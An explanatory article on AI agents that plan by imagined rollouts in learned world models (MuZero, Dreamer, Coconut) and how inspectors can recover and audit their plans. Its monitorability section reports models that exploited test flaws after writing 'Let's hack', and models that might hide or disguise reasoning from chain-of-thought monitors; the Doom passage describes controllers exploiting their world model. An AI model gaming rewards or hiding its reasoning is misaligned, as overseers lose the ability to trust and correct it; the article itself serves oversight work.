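# Planning by imagined rollouts in learned world models, and how to oversee it

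## What latent planning is and what an inspector needs to find out

In latent planning, an AI agent chooses its actions by simulating their consequences in a learned model of its surroundings. Each simulated situation is a vector (a list of numbers), and no step of the simulation is in words. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers developed it on games and simulated control tasks and later applied it to robots and self-driving cars. A person judging why such an agent acted as it did cannot read its plan directly and has to reconstruct it from the agent's internal numbers.

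### The parts of a latent planner

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction of two aisles. The short aisle takes 10 seconds to drive, but a person is working in it. The long aisle takes 25 seconds and is empty.

A neural network called the *encoder* compresses an image from the robot's camera into a *latent state*, say a vector of 64 numbers. Training determines what the vector represents, and information such as the distance to the nearest person may be spread across all 64 numbers. A second network, the *dynamics model*, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The encoder and dynamics model, usually with a further network that predicts reward, make up the *world model*, a learned function that predicts what follows from a state and an action.

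*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names three properties that set a world model apart from other predictors: its predictions depend on what the agent does, it can run repeatedly on its own output, and something downstream uses the predictions to make decisions. A weather forecast lacks the first property. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that some authors also apply it to networks that carry predictive information without a separate dynamics function. An inspector is much better off with a separate dynamics function, because she can run it with actions she chooses.

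An *imagined rollout* is what comes out when the dynamics model runs repeatedly. From the present latent state z₀ and an action a₀ it computes z₁, from z₁ and a₁ it computes z₂, and so on, while the robot stands still. Rollouts alone favour no action, so the planner also needs a score. *Reward* is the number that the designers attach to what happens at a step: here +10 for delivering the parcel, −0.1 for every second that passes and −100 for touching a person. *Value* is the model's estimate of the total future reward from a given state onward, and it allows a planner to stop simulating long before the delivery. A planner that looks three steps ahead can score a sequence of actions as

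r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(z₃)

where the r's are predicted rewards, V(z₃) is the value of the last imagined state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the rollouts run all the way to the delivery, the robot compares two totals:

| | Short aisle, person present | Long aisle, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined driving time | 10 s | 25 s |
| Imagined probability of contact | 3% | 0% |
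| Delivery | +10 | +10 |
| Cost of time | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Expected cost of contact | −3.0 | 0 |
| Score | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The robot takes the long aisle. Its *policy* is whatever maps its present state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A policy may include a comparison like the one in the table, or it may be a network that maps state directly to action without comparing anything.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning during training

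The robot in the example simulates both aisles while it stands at the junction, so it is doing *decision-time planning*. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a computation that yields a single action for the current state. The agent typically unrolls the model forward from that state, makes local value estimates, acts, and then discards the estimates. *Training-time planning*, which they call background planning, uses simulated experience to improve a stored value estimate or policy for many states, not just the current one. A robot trained this way gets its action at the junction from a quick pass through a network, without simulating either aisle.

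Where evidence of a plan can exist depends on when the agent plans. If it plans at decision time, engineers can log its rollouts, provided they set up logging beforehand. If it planned only during training, there is no plan to find at the junction, and any comparison of the aisles survives only as a trace in the network's weights. Among the best-known families of agents, MuZero searches at decision time, Dreamer learns its policy from imagined rollouts during training, and planners built on joint-embedding predictive architectures search at decision time for actions that bring the imagined state close to a goal.

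Alver and Precup describe planning as a procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better *according to the model*. That policy can be worse in the world. For simple planners that keep their values in a table, they compare the policy from a single step of improvement with the policy from planning until nothing improves any further. They prove that if the model reverses the true ranking of these two policies, the single-step policy does at least as well in reality, so the extra planning brings no benefit.

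### From Craik to "World Models"

The idea of planning with an internal model predates the machines that now do it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought translates events into symbols, infers other symbols from them, and translates these back into events. He wrote that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and conclude which is best. Craik thought such a model need not look like what it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. He also held that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. Both points apply to latent states with little adjustment.

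Craik offers less certain support for the view that reasoning needs no language. He wanted "symbol" to cover far more than words, but according to *What are mental models?*, he also thought that human reasoning rested on verbal rules. The same page traces the idea of reasoning by experiments on a mental diagram to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1896.

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with two neural networks, a controller and a second network that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived this design using deep learning in *World Models* (2018). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls their paper an explicit homage to the earlier work and says the tools were what was new. Their agent had three components: a vision network that compressed each video frame into a small vector, a memory network that predicted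 a probability distribution over the next vector, and a very small controller that chose the action.

In a car-racing game, the vector had 32 numbers and the controller had only 867 adjustable parameters. With the vision network alone, the agent scored an average of 632 over 100 trials. When the controller could also read the memory network's internal state, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 required to solve the game. Ha and Schmidhuber say that this agent does not roll out hypothetical futures while it drives. The controller reacts to the memory network's state, which already carries information about what is likely to come next. So an agent that has a world model does not necessarily plan.

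Their second experiment is a simple example of training-time planning. In a scenario from the game Doom, the agent must dodge fireballs and scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions. In the real game it then survived for about 1,100 steps, above the 750 that counts as solving the task. Other controllers transferred less well. Some found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the simulation contains. With temperature almost at zero, the controller scored 2,086 in the simulation but only 193 in the game, below the 210 of an agent acting at random. At the best setting, it scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the game. Such failures are called *model exploitation*,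 which means that the planner settles on a plan because the world model, or its scoring, makes that plan look better than it is.

### In what sense this is reasoning

According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision-time planning in reinforcement learning usually means that an agent interacts with a world model to determine which actions will have good consequences. The warehouse robot does this. It simulates alternative actions, compares the outcomes and picks an action because of its simulated outcome, much as Craik's organism does. It seems fair to call this reasoning, in a thin sense that requires neither understanding nor the ability to give grounds. The racing agent does not reason even in this sense while it is driving.

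The reasoning is also non-linguistic in a strong sense. No words occur between the camera and the motors, and a linguist could not decipher the vectors like a foreign language, because no community of speakers shares the code. A *decoder*, a network that turns a latent state into an image, can produce a picture of the imagined aisle. A *probe*, a small network that engineers train afterwards, can estimate one chosen quantity, such as the distance to the person. These are *readouts*, ways of presenting a latent state to a human, and the robot need not use any of them to choose an action. Zidan and colleagues list the decoder as optional, and MuZero has none. Even a good decoder can be a poor guide to what the controller relies on. In the Doom experiment, the reconstructed frames sometimes showed the wrong number of monsters, but the policy still worked.

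Much of the plan is still readable, because the imagined actions are ordinary commands such as "turn left" and the scores are ordinary numbers. But nobody can read the sequence of states between them without help.

### Language models that think in vectors

Some language models also do part of their reasoning in vectors and are easy to confuse with latent planners. A language model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, in text called a *chain of thought*. At each position it computes an internal vector, turns the vector into a word and takes the word as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the conversion into words and feeds the last internal vector straight back as the next input. They first trained GPT-2, a small language model, on written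 reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors in stages, starting with the first step.

On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of statements, Coconut answered 97.0% correctly, compared with 77.5% for written chains of thought. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Coconut did worse than written chains of thought, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%. Hao and colleagues interpret the vectors as a search that keeps several paths open. In their worked example, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one concept after the first vector. After the second, it gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch.

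That interpretation is in some doubt. In their own results, a control that kept the staged training but replaced the vectors with a fixed filler symbol scored 96.6% on ProsQA. It reached only 24.1% on GSM8k, so the vectors do seem to contribute something there. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that comparable models without latent recurrence, and even untrained models, show the kind of reasoning patterns credited to it. The experiments in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) suggest that Coconut's vectors act mainly as placeholders and that some of its gains may come from shortcuts in the data. However, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that editing the vectors along directions found with probes improved performance without retraining. Successful edits are good evidence that the vectors carry usable information, but weaker evidence of a search.

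However that dispute is resolved, Coconut needs no model of an environment. It is trained to predict the remaining text, and it never predicts what the world will be like after an action. Zidan and colleagues discuss it alongside world-model imagination, but it lacks the first of their three properties. If the robot predicts a latent state for three seconds into the short aisle, an inspector can send it down the aisle for three seconds (with a dummy in place of the person), encode what the camera then sees and compare the two vectors. She can't run this check on a Coconut vector because it doesn't predict an observation.

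### What overseers stand to lose

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for caring whether an AI system reasons in words. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps that depend on each other therefore has to pass through this text, the chain of thought, at some point. Because models first learn from human writing, people can by default understand the chain of thought, and a second program can check it for signs of misconduct. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

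Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought. Models need to think out loud on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones. The second reason is weaker because training could remove the tendency. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought may look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning happens elsewhere, that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and that more capable models may learn to disguise what they write. They also expect that monitoring could stop being useful as models change. Heavier reinforcement learning may pull the text away from plain English, and training that rewards good-looking reasoning may make the text a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. New architectures that reason in a continuous latent space might not have to put any of their reasoning into words.

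In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called the last of these probably the most worrying. He recalled that ten years earlier people expected agents to be networks that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, so overseers could judge them only by their behaviour, and said that "we were lucky" to get agents that reason in language. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats whether frontier models will shift to latent reasoning as an open question, and suggests that moving a model away from the natural-language reasoning it learns in pretraining would take a lot of optimization pressure.

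Latent planners are the kind of agent people expected before language models happened to reason in readable text. Inspectors can't rely on the argument that long reasoning must pass through text, because a rollout carries its intermediate results from z₀ to z₁ to z₂ in vectors, for as many steps as the designers allow. When the dynamics model is a separate component, an inspector can still examine more than behaviour, by recording its rollouts, testing them, and altering them to see what the agent does.

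### Four things to find out

For each action, an inspector needs to know what future the agent simulated, whether that simulation was accurate, whether it determined the action, and what criteria the agent used to score the simulated future.

Finding the simulated future means recovering both the chosen future and the rejected alternatives, then putting them into a form a person can understand. An *accurate rollout* matches what would really happen under the same actions. A *faithful readout* conveys the information on which the planner's choice depended. These two standards are easy to confuse, partly because some papers call both "faithful". If the robot wrongly simulates an empty short aisle and the decoded picture shows one, the readout may be faithful even though the rollout is wrong.

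Small errors in the world model can reverse a decision. Suppose the true probability of contact in the short aisle is 3% but the world model predicts 1%. The short aisle then scores 8.0 against 7.5, and the robot drives towards the person. The choice flips at 1.5%, and no one would notice such a small difference in a decoded image.

A simulated future can be accurate and still have played no part in the robot's choice. The robot's policy may have learned to take the long aisle at this junction regardless of the camera input, while the rollouts run alongside without affecting the choice. The log would look the same if the robot had used the rollouts to choose. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector has to change the simulated future, for instance by removing the person from it, and see whether the robot's choice changes.

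The score can mislead the inspector even when everything else is in order. Suppose the designers forgot the penalty for contact, and the rollout has the robot waiting 20 seconds behind the person until the way is clear. The short aisle now takes 30 seconds and scores 7.0, so the robot again takes the long one. The decoded picture shows a person in the short aisle, the prediction is correct, and the simulation did determine the robot's choice, but the score doesn't account for the person's safety. On a day when the person stands close to the shelves and the robot doesn't need to wait, the short aisle scores 9.0, and the robot drives past the person at full speed.

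## Finding the plan in a tree-search agent: MuZero

MuZero chooses each action by building a tree of imagined futures and counting how often it explored each branch. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a successor to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by searching with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero has no simulator, so it learns a world model from play and searches in that.

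The model has three networks. The *representation network* is the encoder, which in Atari games computes z₀ from the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics network* is the dynamics model and also predicts the reward for each step. The *prediction network* takes a latent state and returns its value and a *prior*, a probability for each action. The prior is an initial estimate of the action probabilities that a search from that state would produce.

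### Growing the tree

MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. According to *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020), the name refers to the random games that older Go programs played to estimate who was winning. MuZero uses the predicted value instead.

The root of the tree is z₀. Every other node is an imagined latent state, and the branches leaving a node are actions. For each branch, the program stores the prior P(a), the number of visits N(a), the predicted reward and the average return Q(a). Each search runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation adds one node.

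A simulation begins with *selection*. At the root, and then at each node it reaches, MuZero takes the action with the highest score, until it arrives at an action it has not tried before. The score is

Q̄(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) · (c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

where Q̄(a) is the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of visits to all the actions at that node together, c₁ is 1.25 and c₂ is 19,652. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. The logarithm hardly matters at these search lengths: after 800 simulations it has raised the factor of 1.25 only to 1.29.

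In the next stage, *expansion*, the dynamics network runs once on the untried action to produce a new latent state and a reward, and the prediction network computes that state's value and priors. In the *backup* stage, MuZero adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the new state's value, weighted by γ as before. It includes this return in the first branch's running average Q and adds one to that branch's visit count. It does the same for each later branch on the path, counting only the rewards from that branch onward.

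### A search by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot runs MuZero and has two actions, "ahead" and "turn". At the junction, the short aisle with the person in it lies ahead, and the robot has to turn to enter the long one. Each action moves it half the length of an aisle. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and the designers have fixed the rescaling so that a return of 5 becomes 0 and a return of 10 becomes 1. The prediction network gives "ahead" a slightly higher prior (0.52) than "turn" (0.48).

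The example follows two conventions from *MuZero pseudocode*, GitHub user ipsec's copy of the published program outline. An untried action has a rescaled value of 0, and evaluating the root counts as a visit, so N starts at 1.

In the first simulation, "ahead" scores 0.52 × 1.25 = 0.65 and "turn" scores 0.48 × 1.25 = 0.60, so MuZero simulates going ahead. The dynamics network predicts a reward of −0.5 for five seconds of driving, and the prediction network gives the new state a value of 8.5, for a return of 8.0. The value of 8.5 is too high because it leaves out most of the risk to the person standing in the second half of the aisle.

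The second simulation goes ahead again and continues into the second half, where the predicted reward is −3.5 (−0.5 for time and −3.0 for the expected penalty for contact). The next state has a value of 10 for the delivery still to come. The return is −0.5 − 3.5 + 10 = 6.0, so the average for "ahead" drops from 8.0 to 7.0. The bonus for the untried action, "turn", is now large enough that the third simulation tries it.

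| Simulation | Score of "ahead" | Score of "turn" | Actions simulated | Return | "Ahead" afterwards | "Turn" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | ahead | 8.0 | 1 visit, average 8.0 | no visits |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.85 | ahead, ahead | 6.0 | 2 visits, average 7.0 | no visits |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.04 | turn | 7.5 | 2 visits, average 7.0 | 1 visit, average 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.10 | turn, ahead | 7.5 | 2 visits, average 7.0 | 2 visits, average 7.5 |
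| 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | turn, ahead, ahead | 7.5 | 2 visits, average 7.0 | 3 visits, average 7.5 |

### From visit counts to an action

MuZero chooses its action from the visit counts, and the averages affect the choice only through those counts. It can take the most visited action, "turn", or draw an action at random with probabilities proportional to N(a) raised to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. At T = 1, the robot has a 60% chance of turning. At T = 0.25, the setting for the last part of Atari training, the chance is 84%. During training, MuZero also mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that it tries actions it would otherwise neglect. An inspector who finds a strange action in a log therefore needs to know whether the search favoured it or a random draw produced it.

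The priors can also decide which action the robot takes. If they had been 0.6 for "ahead" and 0.4 for "turn", with everything else unchanged, the fifth simulation would have tried "ahead" instead. "Ahead" would then have had three visits and an average of 6.7, against two visits and 7.5 for "turn", and the robot would have driven towards the person even though its own estimates favoured turning. The averages count for much more in a search of 800 simulations, but in a short search the most visited action may be the one the network favoured before the search began.

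### What training demands of the latent state

To train the networks, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of recorded play, encode the observation at its start, and run the dynamics network for K = 5 steps on the actions that the agent really took. They then adjust all three networks together to reduce the loss

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(yₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the steps from k = 0 to K. The first term compares the predicted reward rₖ with the reward uₖ that the agent received. The second compares the predicted value vₖ with a target yₖ, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, the target is the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. The third compares the prior pₖ with πₖ, the share of visits each action received in the search the agent ran at that point. The last term keeps the networks' weights θ small.

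In the example the shares are 40% and 60%, so training would move the priors at this junction from 0.52 and 0.48 towards 0.40 and 0.60. The next search would then start by favouring the long aisle. Over time the network learns to produce directly much of what previously required search.

MuZero's loss has no term for reconstructing observations, so its latent states don't have to keep enough detail to redraw the scene. The latent states of the generic world model in Oh's tutorial do, because that model includes a decoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

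MuZero's loss does not require a predicted latent state to match an encoded one either. The two vectors may differ greatly and still lead to the same rewards, values and priors, so sending the robot down the aisle and comparing the prediction with the encoded camera image is a less reliable check. It is fairer to run the prediction network on both vectors and compare the outputs.

### Value equivalence

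Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what such a model has to get right. Value-based planning uses a model for one operation, the *Bellman update*. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update computes

(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [r + γv(s′)]

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and the average is over the actions π might choose and the states that might result. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. Planning that uses only those policies and functions proceeds in the same way with either model.

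A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot is approaching a blind corner, and the way beyond it is equally likely to be clear, with a value of 10, or blocked, with a value of 4. One model predicts both outcomes with the correct probabilities, while a second always predicts that the way is half blocked, with a value of 7. If the rewards are the same, both models give the same update for this value function, even though the second predicts a situation that never occurs.

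The test gets harder as the sets grow. If they include every possible policy and function, only a perfect model passes. Grimm and colleagues also bound how much of the model smaller sets leave undetermined. In a world with 10 states, two actions and known rewards, the model's transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. If the model has to be right about five independent functions under two independent policies, up to 100 dimensions of freedom remain, and with ten functions none remain.

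"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that a small network should not use its capacity on details that never affect a decision. In its experiments on simple navigation, catching and balancing tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small.

MuZero's training covers many functions. Grimm and colleagues include the components of its prior and the separate bins into which its Atari version divides the value. Separate bins distinguish a guaranteed value of 7 from an even chance of 10 or 4. But the original dynamics network is deterministic and returns a single next state, so one vector has to represent both the clear path and the blocked one. A picture decoded from that vector might show either path or a blur of the two.

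An inspector's worry is that MuZero's model may lose distinctions that matter to people but not to the reward. For example, if the designers penalize contact with a pallet as heavily as contact with a person, and the two call for the same driving, the model may represent both in the same way. It may also keep them apart, since the loss doesn't reward discarding the distinction. The equivalence also holds only for the policies it covers, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the learned model is poor at evaluating unseen policies.

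### What a log of the search contains

Engineers can record the whole tree without interpreting anything. For the five simulations above, the record would look like this:

| Imagined actions | Visits | Predicted reward for the last action | Predicted value of the state reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | 2 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| ahead, ahead | 1 | −3.5 | 10 |
| turn | 3 | −1.25 | 8.75 |
| turn, ahead | 2 | −1.25 | 10 |
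| turn, ahead, ahead | 1 | +10 | 0 |

The log would also hold the priors and the average returns. An inspector could tell from it that the robot considered the short aisle, simulated it to the end and marked it down because something in the second half lowered the return by about 3 points more than the driving time would. The inspector could also see that the search never simulated turning back halfway down the short aisle.

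But the log doesn't show what that something is. A person, a wet floor and a badly parked forklift could all produce the same −3.5. The only other record of the situation is the latent state, which in the original system has 9,216 numbers per node in Atari and 92,416 in Go. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder during training to examine these latent states.

Some branches of the search tree represent situations that could not occur in the real game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, because it cannot consult the real game deeper in the tree. There, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves a low prior. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. A rollout that contains an illegal move is therefore not proof of a fault, although an inspector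 would want to know how many visits it received.

The predicted rewards need care as well. In board games with no points along the way, MuZero doesn't train a reward prediction at all, so the search's scores depend only on the predicted values. In Atari, the network compresses rewards with roughly a square root, assigns a probability to each whole number from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale, takes the average and reverses the compression. This makes rare, large penalties look smaller than they are. Suppose the warehouse robot used the same scheme, and its network had correctly learned that the second half of the short aisle loses 0.5 points 97% of the time and 100.5 points 3% of the time. The true average is −3.5, but the scheme yields about −1.2. The short aisle would then score 8.3 against 7.5 for the long one, and the robot would drive towards the person even though its model of the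 risk was correct. The search uses only the final −1.2, but the network's raw probabilities still show the 3%, so engineers should log those too.

If nobody logged the search tree, inspectors may still be able to rebuild it by rerunning the search with the old networks. To do this, they need the weights in use at the time, the observations and the settings for any random noise, so the operator must have kept all three. A version called MuZero Reanalyze already reruns the search routinely on stored observations, but with newer networks, to get fresh training targets.

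### Results and later versions

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best agent, which did not plan. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Planning helped much more in Go than in Atari, where gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and the agent did well with just one.

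Several later versions of MuZero change what an inspector will find. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles games with chance events such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero, which handles very large or continuous sets of actions, such as steering angles. EfficientZero adds a loss term for the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. Comparing those two vectors is therefore a much more reasonable test on EfficientZero than on the original MuZero. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero methods, lists Gumbel MuZero alongside EfficientZero as a way to learn more efficiently.

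Researchers were still building on this family in 2025 and 2026. *TransZero* (2025) replaces MuZero's one-node-at-a-time expansion with a transformer that expands parts of the tree in parallel. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) cites both the Gumbel and the Stochastic versions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) counts MuZero among the major families of deep reinforcement learning. These works are evidence of use in research, but they don't establish which versions, if any, control machines outside the laboratory.

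## Finding the plan in an agent trained in imagination: Dreamer

During training, Dreamer uses its world model to simulate short futures and adjusts a policy according to how they turn out, but it does not simulate futures when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) presents the third generation, DreamerV3, which was run on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Dreamer has no search tree like MuZero's, so an inspector has to decide what else could count as the agent's plan.

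### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. The *deterministic* part, h, works as a memory, which the model computes from the previous latent state and action without any randomness. The *stochastic* part, z, represents what the memory leaves uncertain. It consists of several variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of codes, and the model draws those codes at random from probabilities it has computed. This design is called a *recurrent state-space model*:

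- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- prior: ẑₜ drawn from p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- posterior: zₜ drawn from q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The observation is x. The *prior* predicts the stochastic part without x, and the *posterior*, which comes from the encoder, uses x to correct that prediction. (In MuZero, "prior" meant the initial probability of an action.) According to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), h has 8,192 numbers in the 200-million-parameter model, and each variable in z has 64 possible codes.

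Suppose a worker steps behind a shelf as the warehouse robot approaches. The camera no longer shows her, but h can still encode that she is there. The prior might assign 70% probability to her staying hidden and 30% to her stepping out. If the next image shows her in the aisle, the posterior assigns nearly all its probability to her being there, and the model continues from the corrected state.

In an imagined rollout, the model has no next image to use, so it samples the next state from the prior, and each rollout follows one outcome. At the blind corner, where MuZero had to represent both outcomes in one vector, about half of Dreamer's rollouts would show a clear path and half a blocked one.

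### What the losses ask of the latent state

Three more networks read the latent state. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder redraws the observation. Hafner and colleagues train the whole model on recorded experience by minimizing, at each time step,

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first term penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the recorded observation, reward or continuation. Its observation part is the reconstruction loss. The other two terms are consistency losses, which compare the posterior with the prior using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model predicts better. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, so that the encoder tends to keep information the model can predict.

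Unlike MuZero's loss, the consistency losses train predicted and encoded states to match, so an inspector can fairly compare the two. Engineers can also log the divergence between them while the robot is working, to measure how far each image departs from what the model predicted.

The reconstruction loss also gives the inspector a decoder. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this loss, and the reward and value signals contributed less to the latent state. Some variants, such as *MuDreamer* (2024), learn their world model without reconstructing pixels, so the inspector should check whether the agent she is examining has a decoder.

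To stop the model from making its future easy to predict by throwing information away, Hafner and colleagues clip both consistency losses at 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the losses have no effect below that level. This can distort the predicted probabilities of rare events. Suppose the only uncertainty in a scene is whether a person steps out, that this happens 3% of the time, and that the encoder always recognizes it. Predicting the correct 3% gives an average clipped divergence of 0.03 × 3.51 + 0.97 × 1 = 1.08, while predicting 37% gives 1.00, the lowest possible. Real scenes contain other uncertainty, which can lift the total above the threshold so that training favors the correct figure again. Still, the share of rollouts in which something happens is not necessarily a good estimate of its probability.

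### Training the actor and critic

The *actor* is the policy network, and the *critic* is the network that estimates value. Both learn from imagined rollouts, each starting from the latent state of a recorded moment. At each of 15 steps, the actor picks an action, the model computes the next h and draws the next z from the prior, and the reward and continuation networks make predictions from the result. The rollouts don't use a decoder, so nobody sees these futures unless an engineer decodes them.

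To score a rollout, Dreamer combines the predicted rewards with the critic's values in the *λ-return*, which it computes backwards from the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's value, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the last imagined state, the return is simply the critic's value. If λ is 0, the formula trusts the critic after a single step. If λ is 1, it uses the imagined rewards all the way to the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.997. (Hafner and colleagues print vₜ where this formula has vₜ₊₁. The documentation of a third-party library, torchwm's *Dreamer*, uses the next state's value, which is the usual form.)

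### Three imagined steps

In an imagined rollout, the robot goes down the short aisle, passes the person without touching them, and delivers the parcel. We assume that γ is 1, as in the earlier examples, and that the critic's values are correct.

| Step | Reward | Value of the state reached | λ-return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First half of the aisle | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 + 0.05 × 6.5 + 0.95 × 9.5 = 8.85 |
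| 2. Second half | −0.5 | 10 | −0.5 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| 3. Delivery | +10 | 0 | 10 |

The rewards alone add up to 9.0. The λ-return is slightly lower because the critic's value of 6.5 already reflects the risk of contact in the second half.

Dreamer then compares the return with the critic's value for the starting state. It makes the action more probable if the return is higher and less probable if it is lower, in proportion to the difference. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. If the actor currently goes ahead half the time and turns half the time, the junction has a value of 6.75, midway between 6.0 for the short aisle and 7.5 for the long one. The return from the rollout in the table is 2.10 higher than that, so Dreamer makes "ahead" *more* probable.

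If the model samples contact in 3% of the rollouts down the short aisle, the second reward in that 3% is −100.5 and the λ-return at the junction is −86.15, which is 92.9 below the critic's value. Averaged over rollouts with and without contact, going ahead returns 6.0, and the actor learns to turn. But the other 97% pushed the actor toward going ahead, so an inspector who looked at a dozen of these rollouts might conclude that training had encouraged the robot to drive past people.

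Dreamer handles large penalties better than MuZero in one respect. It averages the possible rewards on their original scale, so a correctly predicted 3% chance of losing 100 points lowers the expected reward by the full 3 points.

DreamerV3 imagines only 15 steps ahead. In the video game Minecraft, where it acts 20 times per second, that covers three quarters of a second, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. No imagined rollout can therefore contain a plan for reaching a diamond, and whatever the agent learns about the distant future reaches the actor through the critic's values. Hafner and colleagues trained 10 agents on this task without human examples. All of them found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, though by the end they did so in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the recurrent model's limited long-term memory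 may explain this low rate.

### What there is to read when the agent acts

In use, Dreamer updates h, encodes the observation into z and samples an action from the actor, which Hafner and colleagues describe as acting "without lookahead". At the junction, engineers can log the latent state and the actor's probabilities. If they run the extra networks, they can also log the critic's value and a decoded image, which shows how the model represents the present. None of these is a simulated future, but h may carry information about what is coming, as the racing agent's memory did, and a policy network can hold something like a plan internally.

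An inspector who wants to see imagined futures can either study the rollouts that trained the actor, if someone saved them, or generate new ones from the state at the junction.

Imagined training rollouts are lost unless engineers save them. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* documentation describes an implementation that generates the rollouts while calculating the actor's loss, so the logging code has to go there. The latent states that DreamerV3 saves with its recorded experience represent situations the agent actually encountered, so they don't preserve the imagined rollouts.

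The volume of imagined data is a serious obstacle. Each update uses 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 states. If every state starts a rollout, as some Dreamer code on Hugging Face suggests, one update produces 15,360 imagined steps. A full Atari run has about 1.5 million updates, which makes roughly 23 billion imagined steps. Storing h alone at two bytes per number would take almost 400 terabytes. Engineers could keep a random sample and the rollouts whose returns differed most from the critic's value, because those changed the policy most. They could also save the weights, starting states and random seeds at intervals and regenerate rollouts on demand.

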